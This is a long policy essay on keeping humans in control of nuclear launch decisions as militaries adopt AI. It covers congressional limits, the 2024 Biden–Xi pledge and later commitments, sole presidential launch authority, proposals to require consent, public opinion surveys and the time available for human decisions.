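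A president could object that choosing how to use a weapon is a matter of tactics, which the Constitution leaves to the commander in chief. Supporters could answer that the bill sets a general policy about one kind of weapon, and that if Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, it should be able to pay for it on conditions. They could also point to 1946, when Congress put nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian commission, although the president could order their transfer to the military. But there is little precedent for restricting how presidents use an existing weapon. Deeks and Waxman found only one case, a law on anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it changed anything. Still, they think people often exaggerate the president's exclusive power over tactics.

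The dispute over the chain of command is harder to settle. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the president alone may choose "the particular personnel" who exercise command over American forces. If the president can pick any officer for a task, perhaps the president can also pick a machine. This is the executive's best argument, but it stretches the word "personnel" a long way. An officer has a duty to refuse unlawful orders and can be court-martialed for obeying them, and neither is true of software.

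Supporters of the ban can reply that it protects the president's authority by keeping a machine from making the president's decision. Congress has often required particular officials to make particular military decisions. For instance, it has made troop withdrawals from South Korea depend on certification by the secretary of defense. But Deeks and Waxman found no case in which Congress had required a president to make a military decision personally.

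Whether Congress can require human approval may depend largely on where the president's power to act comes from. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded in 1981 that Congress can stop a president from delegating a duty that a statute creates. By that reasoning, Congress could probably require a human to approve each operation that relies on section 1642. A president responding to a nuclear attack would instead claim power directly from the Constitution. The 1981 opinion helps the president there because it accepts arrangements that let the chain of command work "swiftly and effectively in time of crisis". Congress's case is therefore weakest when a president would have most reason to want an automated launch.

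Deeks and Waxman suggest that Congress would have a stronger constitutional position if it banned spending on developing an autonomous launch system. The Constitution gives Congress the power to create military forces, so a development ban would be a decision about which weapons the country has. It would also leave the president with no system to activate. Once a system exists, a president might claim a right to override the ban when the nation's survival is at stake, and engineers could hardly build a system that worked only in those cases. A development ban would be harder to enforce for software than for a missile, though, because a government could assemble a launch system from warning and planning tools that Congress had funded for other purposes.

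The nuclear provision in the Senate's 2027 defense bill bans a use, so it is open to the objections Deeks and Waxman describe. Gillibrand's requirement for a vote before fielding is closer to a decision about what belongs in the arsenal, and may be easier to defend. But a court might never rule on either. Deeks and Waxman expected that a president who received a defense bill containing a nuclear ban might sign it, add a statement reserving the powers of the commander in chief, and announce that there were no plans for autonomous launch.

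## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

A president who would resist a ban from Congress may still be willing to make a similar promise to another government. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House readout, the official American summary.

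China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) states the promise in the same English words and lists it among the meeting's "common understandings". The Chinese and American accounts differ on Taiwan, trade and cyberattacks, so the matching words are good evidence that both governments had agreed on this sentence and wanted it made public. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered the promise the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's. But Biden and Xi signed no joint document, and affirming a need is closer to stating an opinion than to accepting an obligation.

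Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters at a White House briefing in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before and that it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, although the sentences around it do, so without his explanation the link to AI would have to be inferred from context.

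Sullivan did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field. He therefore defended starting with a basic principle and building on it. He said it was up to China whether to take further steps. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked if he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, would carry out the agreement.

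### What the wording covers

Suppose a satellite detects a flash that might be a missile launch. Software classifies the flash as an attack and estimates the probability that the classification is correct. A second program identifies the enemy targets within reach and prepares three possible responses. A leader picks one, and a communications network sends the order to the launch crews.

The Lima sentence clearly applies to one of these steps, the leader's choice. Either government could let machines handle all the others without breaking the promise, even though its leader would then rely on them for the evidence of an attack and the list of responses. The two governments also did not agree on any way to check each other's compliance.

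The individual words are also ambiguous. Most people would probably say that no human controls the decision if a system launches unless the leader objects within five minutes, but neither government has defined "control". "Human" could mean a single leader acting alone. "Use" refers to nuclear weapons, so the promise does not cover a conventional attack on an enemy's nuclear command post, even if AI chose the target and the attack provokes a nuclear response. Since the presidents spoke of maintaining control, both presumably thought their existing arrangements already complied.

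People have already begun to read the sentence more broadly than its wording. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes it as a consensus that nuclear weapons are always under human control. That is a larger claim, since control of the weapons could include how a military stores them, moves them and puts them on alert. Sun works on US–China relations and follows the subject closely, so others probably read the sentence this way too.

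### Commitments before and after Lima

The United States had already made a broader promise on its own in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's main public statement of nuclear policy. The review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That wording covers the warning and advice that precede a decision as well as the transmission of the order.

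Three weeks before Lima, the administration had made this a rule for government agencies. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that a framework accompanying a presidential memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from those same actions. Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this one. The rule might still require less than it seems to, because an analyst who sees only the software's conclusion that an attack is under way is in the loop but has little to judge it by.

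Britain promised in a June 2022 defense policy on AI that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. That summer Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that committed them to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make similar commitments.

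Attempts to get more countries to adopt the stronger wording have had mixed results. The United States included it in the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in February 2023. The version that other states began to endorse that November omits the nuclear passage and keeps only general principles for military AI, such as testing and accountability. The passage returned in a document that about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024.

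In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This wording is better than Lima's in one respect. A system that launches when nobody objects would violate it, because silence is not a positive action. But the policy statement contains no penalty and no ban on spending. The prohibition in the Senate committee's 2027 defense bill would be firmer.

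Russia has been much more guarded. Its diplomats have generally opposed new international rules on military AI and argued that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Russia also inherited a Soviet system designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, proposed by Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France, which had each promised human control in their own words. The vote suggests that these three states prefer promises they have written themselves, but they are not necessarily retreating from those promises. The resolution covers much more than the launch decision, and nuclear-armed states rarely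 welcome instructions from the General Assembly on how to run their arsenals.

| Commitment | Who made it | What humans must control or take part in |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision |
| Defense policy on AI, 2022 | Britain | Nuclear weapons, through political control |
| Joint paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use |
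| Framework for agencies, 2024 | United States | The same actions as in the 2022 review |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defense act for fiscal 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's decision |

### Where the pledge stood in late 2026

The United States and China did very little with their Lima statement for more than a year. Their only official talks on AI were in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the statement. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another round. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing followed, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In May 2026, CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm the commitment to human control and to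 let experts from both sides start work on AI in nuclear operations.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month and agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. They met again in Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications. These arrangements could help in an emergency, but they do not establish who must approve a nuclear launch.

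The nearest thing to a renewal of the Lima sentence came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not quote him on nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so on Bessent's account the new understanding covers it, and would also apply to the start of a conventional war, which the Lima sentence does not. However, the new understanding requires less of the human, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by entering the codes that a machine requests.

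It is also unclear how far China shares this account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report of the meeting, Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military operations. Similarly, in May, Trump said he had reached "a very good understanding" with Xi about denuclearization. According to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. An American official's description on television and a Chinese remark about AI in general, the evidence from 2026, are weaker evidence of a promise than the identical sentence both governments published in 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge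 of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and the three presidents issued a declaration after meeting. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI, though the meeting would have been an easy occasion to bring Russia into the 2024 pledge.

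The promised dialogue could still take up the subject. The day before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment from the leaders, with clear directives to begin expert talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the declaration for limiting arsenals or managing risks.

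The record of earlier talks is discouraging. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. One hopeful sign in Shenzhen was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The gap in arsenal size behind that condition remains. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each.

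### Putting the pledge into practice

In the Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to account. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

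Others think a treaty-style negotiation would get in the way. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the new US–China talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations. They want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts, partly because the Geneva meeting stalled. Their advice suits problems such as unreliable software, where each country gains from fixing its own systems whatever the other does, but it is less suited to a launch pledge, which is valuable partly because each side knows the other is bound too.

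Some safeguards need no agreement with other states. In a fail-safe review, a government has independent experts search its nuclear forces for ways a weapon might go off by accident, without authority or because of false information. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in the defense act for fiscal 2022. Reviewers could examine every point where software affects what a leader sees, then ask what would happen if the software were wrong or an intruder had altered it. The findings stay secret, so a government can be frank about its weaknesses, but a rival learns only that a review took place.

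Designers can also keep warning and launch systems separate, with no data connection between them, so that a false alarm cannot become a launch order until a person passes the information on. Kimball proposes technical talks on a related idea, automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Separating the systems adds delay, which matters most to a country that expects to have only minutes to respond. It also doesn't prevent a leader who believes a false alarm from ordering a launch.

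Agreeing on shared definitions would take less effort. American and Chinese officials could start with the awkward cases: whether a launch that proceeds unless someone objects counts as human control, whether software may rank the options a leader sees, and whether an order to raise the alert level is part of "the decision to use". If their answers differed, they would at least learn before a crisis that they had promised different things.

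Experts in unofficial talks have done some of the preparatory work. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and other members of the American and Chinese delegations, comes out of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. In June 2026, Tsinghua's center, CISS, published its own study, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, which welcomes the new government dialogue.

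The newsletter aisafetychina summarizes suggestions from two of the center's experts. One considers a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and prefers narrow tasks, such as agreeing on terminology, running joint or parallel exercises, and setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. She worries that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The channel is therefore relevant to nuclear risk, provided that the officials who answer it can quickly reach the people who control the weapons. The other expert, Sun, would extend the consensus on human control to more nuclear powers, including Britain. Britain would be easy to include because it has already promised to maintain human control. Persuading Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea would be harder but more valuable.

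### Why software limits are hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors have mostly counted large objects. Missile silos are visible in satellite photographs, and New START, the US-Russia treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. To cheat, a country had to spend years building missiles and then hide them.

A limit on software is much easier to undo. Suppose a launch system waits for a coded order from the president. An engineer could change it to proceed if no answer arrives within ten minutes, perhaps by editing only a few lines of code. The building, computers and crews would look the same, and the engineer could make the change after inspectors left.

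Inspectors could ask to read the program, but no government is likely to agree, because knowing how a launch system works makes it easier to disable. One partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from a program's files that changes if anybody alters them. Experts whom both sides trusted might review the program once, and later inspectors would only need to check the number. A matching number would show only that one copy on one machine is the program the experts reviewed. Inspectors would still have to trust the machine that reports the number, and they could not rule out a second system in another building.

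AI makes the problem worse. A modern AI model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in an unfamiliar crisis. Even an honest government might be unable to prove that its own warning software would behave as intended.

Much of human control also depends on habit rather than software. A country could install a button that only a general can press and train its generals to press it within seconds whenever the screen turns red, and an inspector would still find a human in the loop.

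Physical arrangements are easier to check. A state can show a visitor that two officers must turn separate keys, or that no cable joins the warning center to the launch network. States could also demonstrate their procedures to each other in exercises without sharing their code. Each would have some reason to do so, since a rival that believes people are in charge is less likely to mistake a computer fault for the start of a war. But a visitor sees only what the host chooses to show, and China, with the smaller arsenal, may feel it has more to lose from revealing how its command system survives an attack. For now, governments would have to rely mostly on ordinary intelligence and on insiders who disclose what they know.

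### Does the pledge change anything?

A skeptic would say that Biden and Xi gave up nothing. Leaders who guard their power over nuclear weapons have little wish to share it with a machine, and Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would. The promise includes no inspections and no penalty for breaking it, and Trump was free to ignore it when he took office two months later.

China's refusal to join the Seoul document seems to count against the view that the Lima promise required nothing of China. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had refused only weeks earlier and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan replied that there had been no agreement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in 2023 and that there was one now, but he declined to speak for the Chinese. The wording may explain why China accepted one text and not the other. The Seoul document covered actions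 that inform and execute a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China may have waited for a version that would not affect its warning systems. It may also have disliked other parts of the Seoul document, or its origin among American allies and partners.

Supporters of the statement care more about its effect in later years. Sun regards it as a "clear red line" on the military use of AI. The promise was easy to make in 2024 because nobody had to cancel a project to keep it. But if a general proposed in 2032 a system that launches automatically when contact with the capital is lost, keeping the promise might mean giving up something the military badly wants. Opponents of the system inside the government could then argue that the country had given its word, and foreign governments could make the same complaint in public. The promise can do some good this way as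 long as people remember it and can tell when someone has broken it.

The older formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is a useful comparison. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it in 1985. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and three of them did so again in Shenzhen. The formula has lasted for decades, but it does not forbid any particular act, so Russia could endorse it and then make nuclear threats during the war.

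The Lima sentence is somewhat more specific. A system that launched nuclear weapons with no person deciding would plainly break it, and the supporters' case is convincing for such a system. Their case is much less convincing for warning and advice, where, as Kimball writes, all three militaries are racing to add AI. What Biden and Xi affirmed gives no basis for an American complaint about Chinese warning software or a Chinese complaint about American planning tools. The United States would learn more about China's intentions if China now accepted the words "informing and executing" than if it repeated the Lima sentence.

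## Does a single human with launch authority represent those who would die?

Under the American policy that officials call sole authority, the president can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. A president who ordered a strike over the objections of every adviser would still keep the Lima promise, because a human would have made the decision.

Sole launch authority came about more through events than design. Drawing on declassified papers, Knight-Boyle (2025) recounts in *All the King's Weapons* that President Truman had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. The general in charge of the bomb project drafted it, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Truman took control of any further use in August 1945, and in 1948 the National Security Council adopted a paper confirming that the decision belonged to the president. In 1962, President Kennedy told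 Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for this: "History had given him this power."

### How an American launch order works

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president, with news of an attack, from cases where the president wakes up the military. Knight-Boyle, who interviewed former officials, describes much the same steps for both:

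1. Long before any crisis, planners turn the president's written guidance into a set of strike options, and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. A military aide who stays near the president carries the options in a briefcase.
2. In a crisis, a conference call connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. They describe the threat and the options. The president does not have to ask for their advice or follow it.
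3. The president picks an option, asks for a new one if there is time, or does nothing.
4. To prove their identity, the president reads a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", to an officer at the Pentagon's command center. This code does not unlock any weapons.
5. The command center sends the forces a coded message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes.
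6. Crews compare the message with codes in their safes and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

Many people help carry out a launch order, but none of them has to agree that the strike is a good idea. The crews only check that the order is genuine. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. Rules like this prevent a rogue officer, but not a president, from starting a war.

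Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning and asked for a strike, he would have wanted to know why before going further. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Missile crews in underground bunkers could hardly object, since they would not know why the order had come.

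Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on launch orders, though they had no legal power to block one. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told military leaders to come to him or the secretary of state before carrying out a launch order. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers to call him if such an order came in the last days of Trump's first term.

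Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify, than about one who goes mad on an ordinary day. By his reasoning, killing 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it demonstrably saved 170 million Americans. The law gives foreign civilians some weight, but the attacker's officers and lawyers decide how much.

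### Other nuclear-armed states

Governments keep many of these procedures secret. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, pieced together what was publicly known in early 2019.

| Country | Who decides | Role of others |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | The defense minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorization; it is unclear whether either can block it |
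| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Xi might consult the Communist Party's top leaders |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official authenticate the order |
| France | President | The head of the president's military office reportedly enters a second code |
| India | Prime minister, within a council of senior ministers | The national security adviser may have to pass on the order |
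| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister | Members seek consensus, but a majority is enough |

The committees may matter less than they seem to. Lewis and Tertrais think the decision in China would probably be Xi's alone, because he was the only civilian on the country's commission. By early 2026, purges had reportedly reduced the commission to Xi and one general. Under India's military doctrine, the final decision rests solely with the prime minister. Pakistan has the most collective procedure, but Lewis and Tertrais suspect its generals would decide in practice. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 gave the army chief even more power.

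Britain also has a form of consent in advance. Each new prime minister writes a secret letter to the commander of each missile submarine, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The options have included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving it to the commander's judgment, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Russia's Perimetr system would let duty officers launch if someone had activated the system, nuclear weapons had exploded on Russian soil, and contact with the leadership was lost. A human would still decide, but voters probably wouldn't know who that person was.

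None of the six procedures includes a vote by the legislature.

### The case for a single decision-maker

Defenders of sole authority usually start by arguing that launch decisions must be made quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics also accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress. That is a good reason to let one person order retaliation but a weak one for first use, since a president who is not under nuclear attack usually has some choice about when to act.

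A second defense of sole authority is that it makes clear who decides. Knight-Boyle points out that if two people must agree and one is dead or out of reach, the country might be unable to respond. A list of substitutes would solve this, much as the line of succession does for the presidency. She also worries that the two might disagree, but allowing for disagreement is the purpose of requiring a second person's agreement for first use.

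Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that one virtue of the system is that it keeps the decision in civilian rather than military hands. Eisenhower gave launch authority to military officials, and until 1968 standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country was responsible. Later presidents took these powers back. This history is a strong argument against relying on generals, but not against requiring the consent of another elected civilian.

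A president who has won a national election can claim to represent the people who would die, but voters choose a president for four years on many issues, and a second-term president cannot run again. Prime ministers who share the decision with colleagues also have a claim to represent the public, and Lewis and Tertrais find little evidence that adversaries take their countries' nuclear threats less seriously.

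Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and she considers this a reason to eliminate the weapons. Her objections to requiring a second signature are convincing for retaliation, but their strength for first use depends largely on who would sign.

### Proposals to add consent

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to give that consent. The Senate version of their bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would prohibit funding a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Of the main proposals, this one comes closest to giving the people who would die a say, because members of Congress answer to voters in every part of the country, although foreigners would still have no say.

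Congress last declared war in 1942 and has since preferred looser authorizations, which would not satisfy the bill. The bill might therefore amount to a ban on first use in practice. But if Congress did declare war and authorized nuclear strikes in general terms, the president would again decide alone when to carry them out.

The bill leaves retaliation to the president, so the definition of first use is crucial. Under the 2019 version, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019), the president alone would determine whether an enemy had struck first. The 2025 text instead requires the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. That prevents a president from relabeling a first strike as retaliation, but it raises two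 problems:

- A missile in flight has arguably not struck anything yet. The bill might therefore forbid launching on warning, before any warhead lands, which its sponsors may or may not intend.
- The definition does not say that the country the president attacks must be the one that struck first.

Betts and Waxman (2017) propose a lighter check in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*. The defense secretary would certify that a launch order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate the task. The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack", so it would not restrict retaliation.

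These officials would be poor representatives of the people who would die. The president appoints and can dismiss them, and neither would have to judge whether the strike was wise, so a legal but disastrous order would pass. The attorney general also oversees the Office of Legal Counsel, whose record on the use of force suggests that certification might not be hard to get.

The plan is better understood as a safeguard for human control. It would slow a rash president, make it harder for a hacker to insert a false order, and give officers firm legal grounds to refuse an order that lacked the certificates. Betts and Waxman also want to protect presidents from officers who disobey a valid order because they doubt it. At present, stopping a reckless president may depend on officers disobeying orders, which Betts and Waxman consider unreliable and bad for civilian control.

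Critics answered quickly. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years, though cautious presidents and good luck could also explain that record. Knight-Boyle objects more specifically that officials might argue over whether "conditions of enemy attack" exist while the military waits for an answer. She has the same concern about a 2025 bill by Representative Scott Peters, which would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal.

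*Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018) describes a plan to require the consent of the vice president and the speaker of the House for a launch. Both are elected and the president can't fire either of them, so they would be freer to refuse than a cabinet member. The speaker may also belong to the opposing party. But two people deciding in private would give the public much less of a say than a vote in Congress.

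### Fisher's thought experiment

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who studied negotiation, suggested a way to make the president feel the consequences of a launch. Surgeons would implant the launch code in a capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, who would accompany the president everywhere with a butcher knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer by hand. Fisher wanted the president to see "what an innocent death is" before ordering millions of them in military jargon. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints the passage.

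Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were appalled. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that "He might never push the button." They assumed that a president thinks more clearly when the victims are far away. Fisher argued that distance also distorts judgment by making the deaths abstract. But his friends were right that some presidents might be unable to kill one person even when they had good reason to order a strike. Having to use the knife would also obstruct retaliation as much as first use.

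Fisher's scheme would require the president to personally kill a volunteer with a knife before launching, but it gives neither the volunteer nor the population a vote. A president willing to kill the volunteer could still start a war that nobody else wanted. One death is also a tiny harm compared with the war, so the scheme depends on the horror of that death to deter the president.

In the mid-1980s, the physicist Owen Chamberlain suggested a related idea, in which the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a family member to live in the other country. Wellerstein compares the problem both men addressed to gambling with someone else's money, since leaders may have a bunker and the public does not. Chamberlain's plan would give leaders a stake in the survival of the enemy's cities, something no domestic vote would do. The draft votes in Congress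 suggest that such a stake could matter.

### Would the public refuse?

Knight-Boyle cites a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole launch authority. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025; republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025) reports that majorities also want Congress and military leaders to have a greater role. Wanting a say in launch decisions doesn't necessarily mean that Americans want restraint.

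In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. The United States could continue a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it when it would kill 2 million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president chose the bomb.

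These answers fit the theory that people resist harm they would suffer themselves. The bomb spared American soldiers and killed foreigners, and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A ratifier who counted only American losses would have chosen the bomb, so a vote of the kind Kant hoped for could have pushed a reluctant president toward nuclear use.

Other surveys suggest that support for a nuclear strike depends heavily on the alternatives. In a 2013 experiment by Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino about destroying a terrorist nuclear laboratory, only about a fifth of Americans preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well. About half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In a 2019 survey about North Korea, most respondents did not want a preventive attack, but support for a nuclear attack barely changed when the expected deaths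 rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. Herzog's respondents were more sensitive to civilian deaths, perhaps because they were comparing strikes and did not have to weigh the lives of foreign civilians against those of American soldiers.

People also change their answers when a survey makes them think about the victims. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 and found less support for bombing the city when they raised the ethics and law of killing civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack made Americans less willing to support one. A legislature that heard such evidence before voting might be more cautious than a person answering an online survey, though legislators would also hear from the families of soldiers.

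No survey can show how people would vote if they expected nuclear retaliation on their own cities. American voters would have much more to lose in a war with Russia or China than they did in the Iran scenario, and the need for their consent might be a real obstacle to first use. Against a country that cannot strike back, Fisher's knife might protect foreign civilians better than a vote would, because the president would have to kill an innocent person before launching, whoever the strike's victims were.

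## How much time is there for a human decision?

Defenders of sole launch authority say that a president under attack has no time to consult anyone. Some military writers now argue more broadly that AI will make fighting too fast for people to approve it. How far they are right depends on the decision. Software may have to block a cyberattack within a fraction of a second, while governments have usually taken days or months to decide on war.

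### The case for machine speed

In 2017 retired Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain, who founded an AI company, described "hyperwar" as "a type of conflict where human decision making is almost entirely absent" (quoted by the American Security Project, a think tank).

Suppose two drone swarms fight over a stretch of coast. One side's software picks a target and fires within two seconds. The other side's software is just as good, but an officer has to approve each shot, which takes 30 seconds. The faster side can fire 15 times before the officer approves anything, and by then the officer's target has moved. Better software helps the officer only until human thinking becomes the slowest part of the process. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls this limit a ceiling and warns that America's adversaries are moving toward machine speed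 faster than America is.

A government that wants to keep people in charge might still take them out of its systems, because it can't easily check whether a rival has done the same. If it wrongly assumes that the rival hasn't, it may lose the battle. The Globalist's *The Uncertain Future of Deterrence* says that against an adversary operating at machine speed, "hesitation becomes vulnerability".

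The speed of a drone battle is a good argument against making a person approve every shot. But it applies only once the fighting has started. Someone had to decide to send the drone swarms, and that person may have had a week to do it.

### Deadlines from microseconds to months

Cyber defense has the shortest deadlines. Deeks describes a Pentagon tool called Tutelage that inspected three million packets of data per second on an unclassified network. A person who checked one packet per second would need almost five weeks to check one second of that traffic. But blocking packets on one's own network is not an escalation decision. Once the tool has stopped the attack, striking back at the attacker's server is less urgent, unless the attacker keeps finding new ways in.

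With drones, the time available depends mostly on how far away the defender spots them. A small drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in 72 seconds, so a crew that detects it at that distance has about a minute to identify it and fire. A swarm leaves far less time for each drone. But a long-range drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour needs nearly three hours to reach a target 500 kilometers away.

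In missile defense, the time available for a human decision depends on the phase of the missile's flight. Wright (2026) explains in *Space-based Missile Defense* that the engines of American, Russian and probably Chinese solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and that engineers could build missiles that burn for less than one. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's proposed missile defense, is supposed to include orbiting interceptors that hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release decoys. Satellites take about a minute to detect the launch, which leaves perhaps two minutes to track the missile, approve the shot and reach the target. After the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for much longer. A company that proposed such a system expected about 15 minutes to intercept them there, enough time for an officer to approve the shot.

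Shooting at a rising rocket is defensive, but a mistake could be very dangerous. The rocket might be carrying a satellite. China alone launched 93 space rockets in 2025 (Wright and Fetter, 2026, *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*), and destroying one near Chinese territory could look like the start of a war. A hit on a real missile may also leave the warhead intact, and it could then explode wherever it lands. Automating defense is therefore not always a safe compromise, and an interceptor of this kind may need a ratifier's consent before anyone switches it on.

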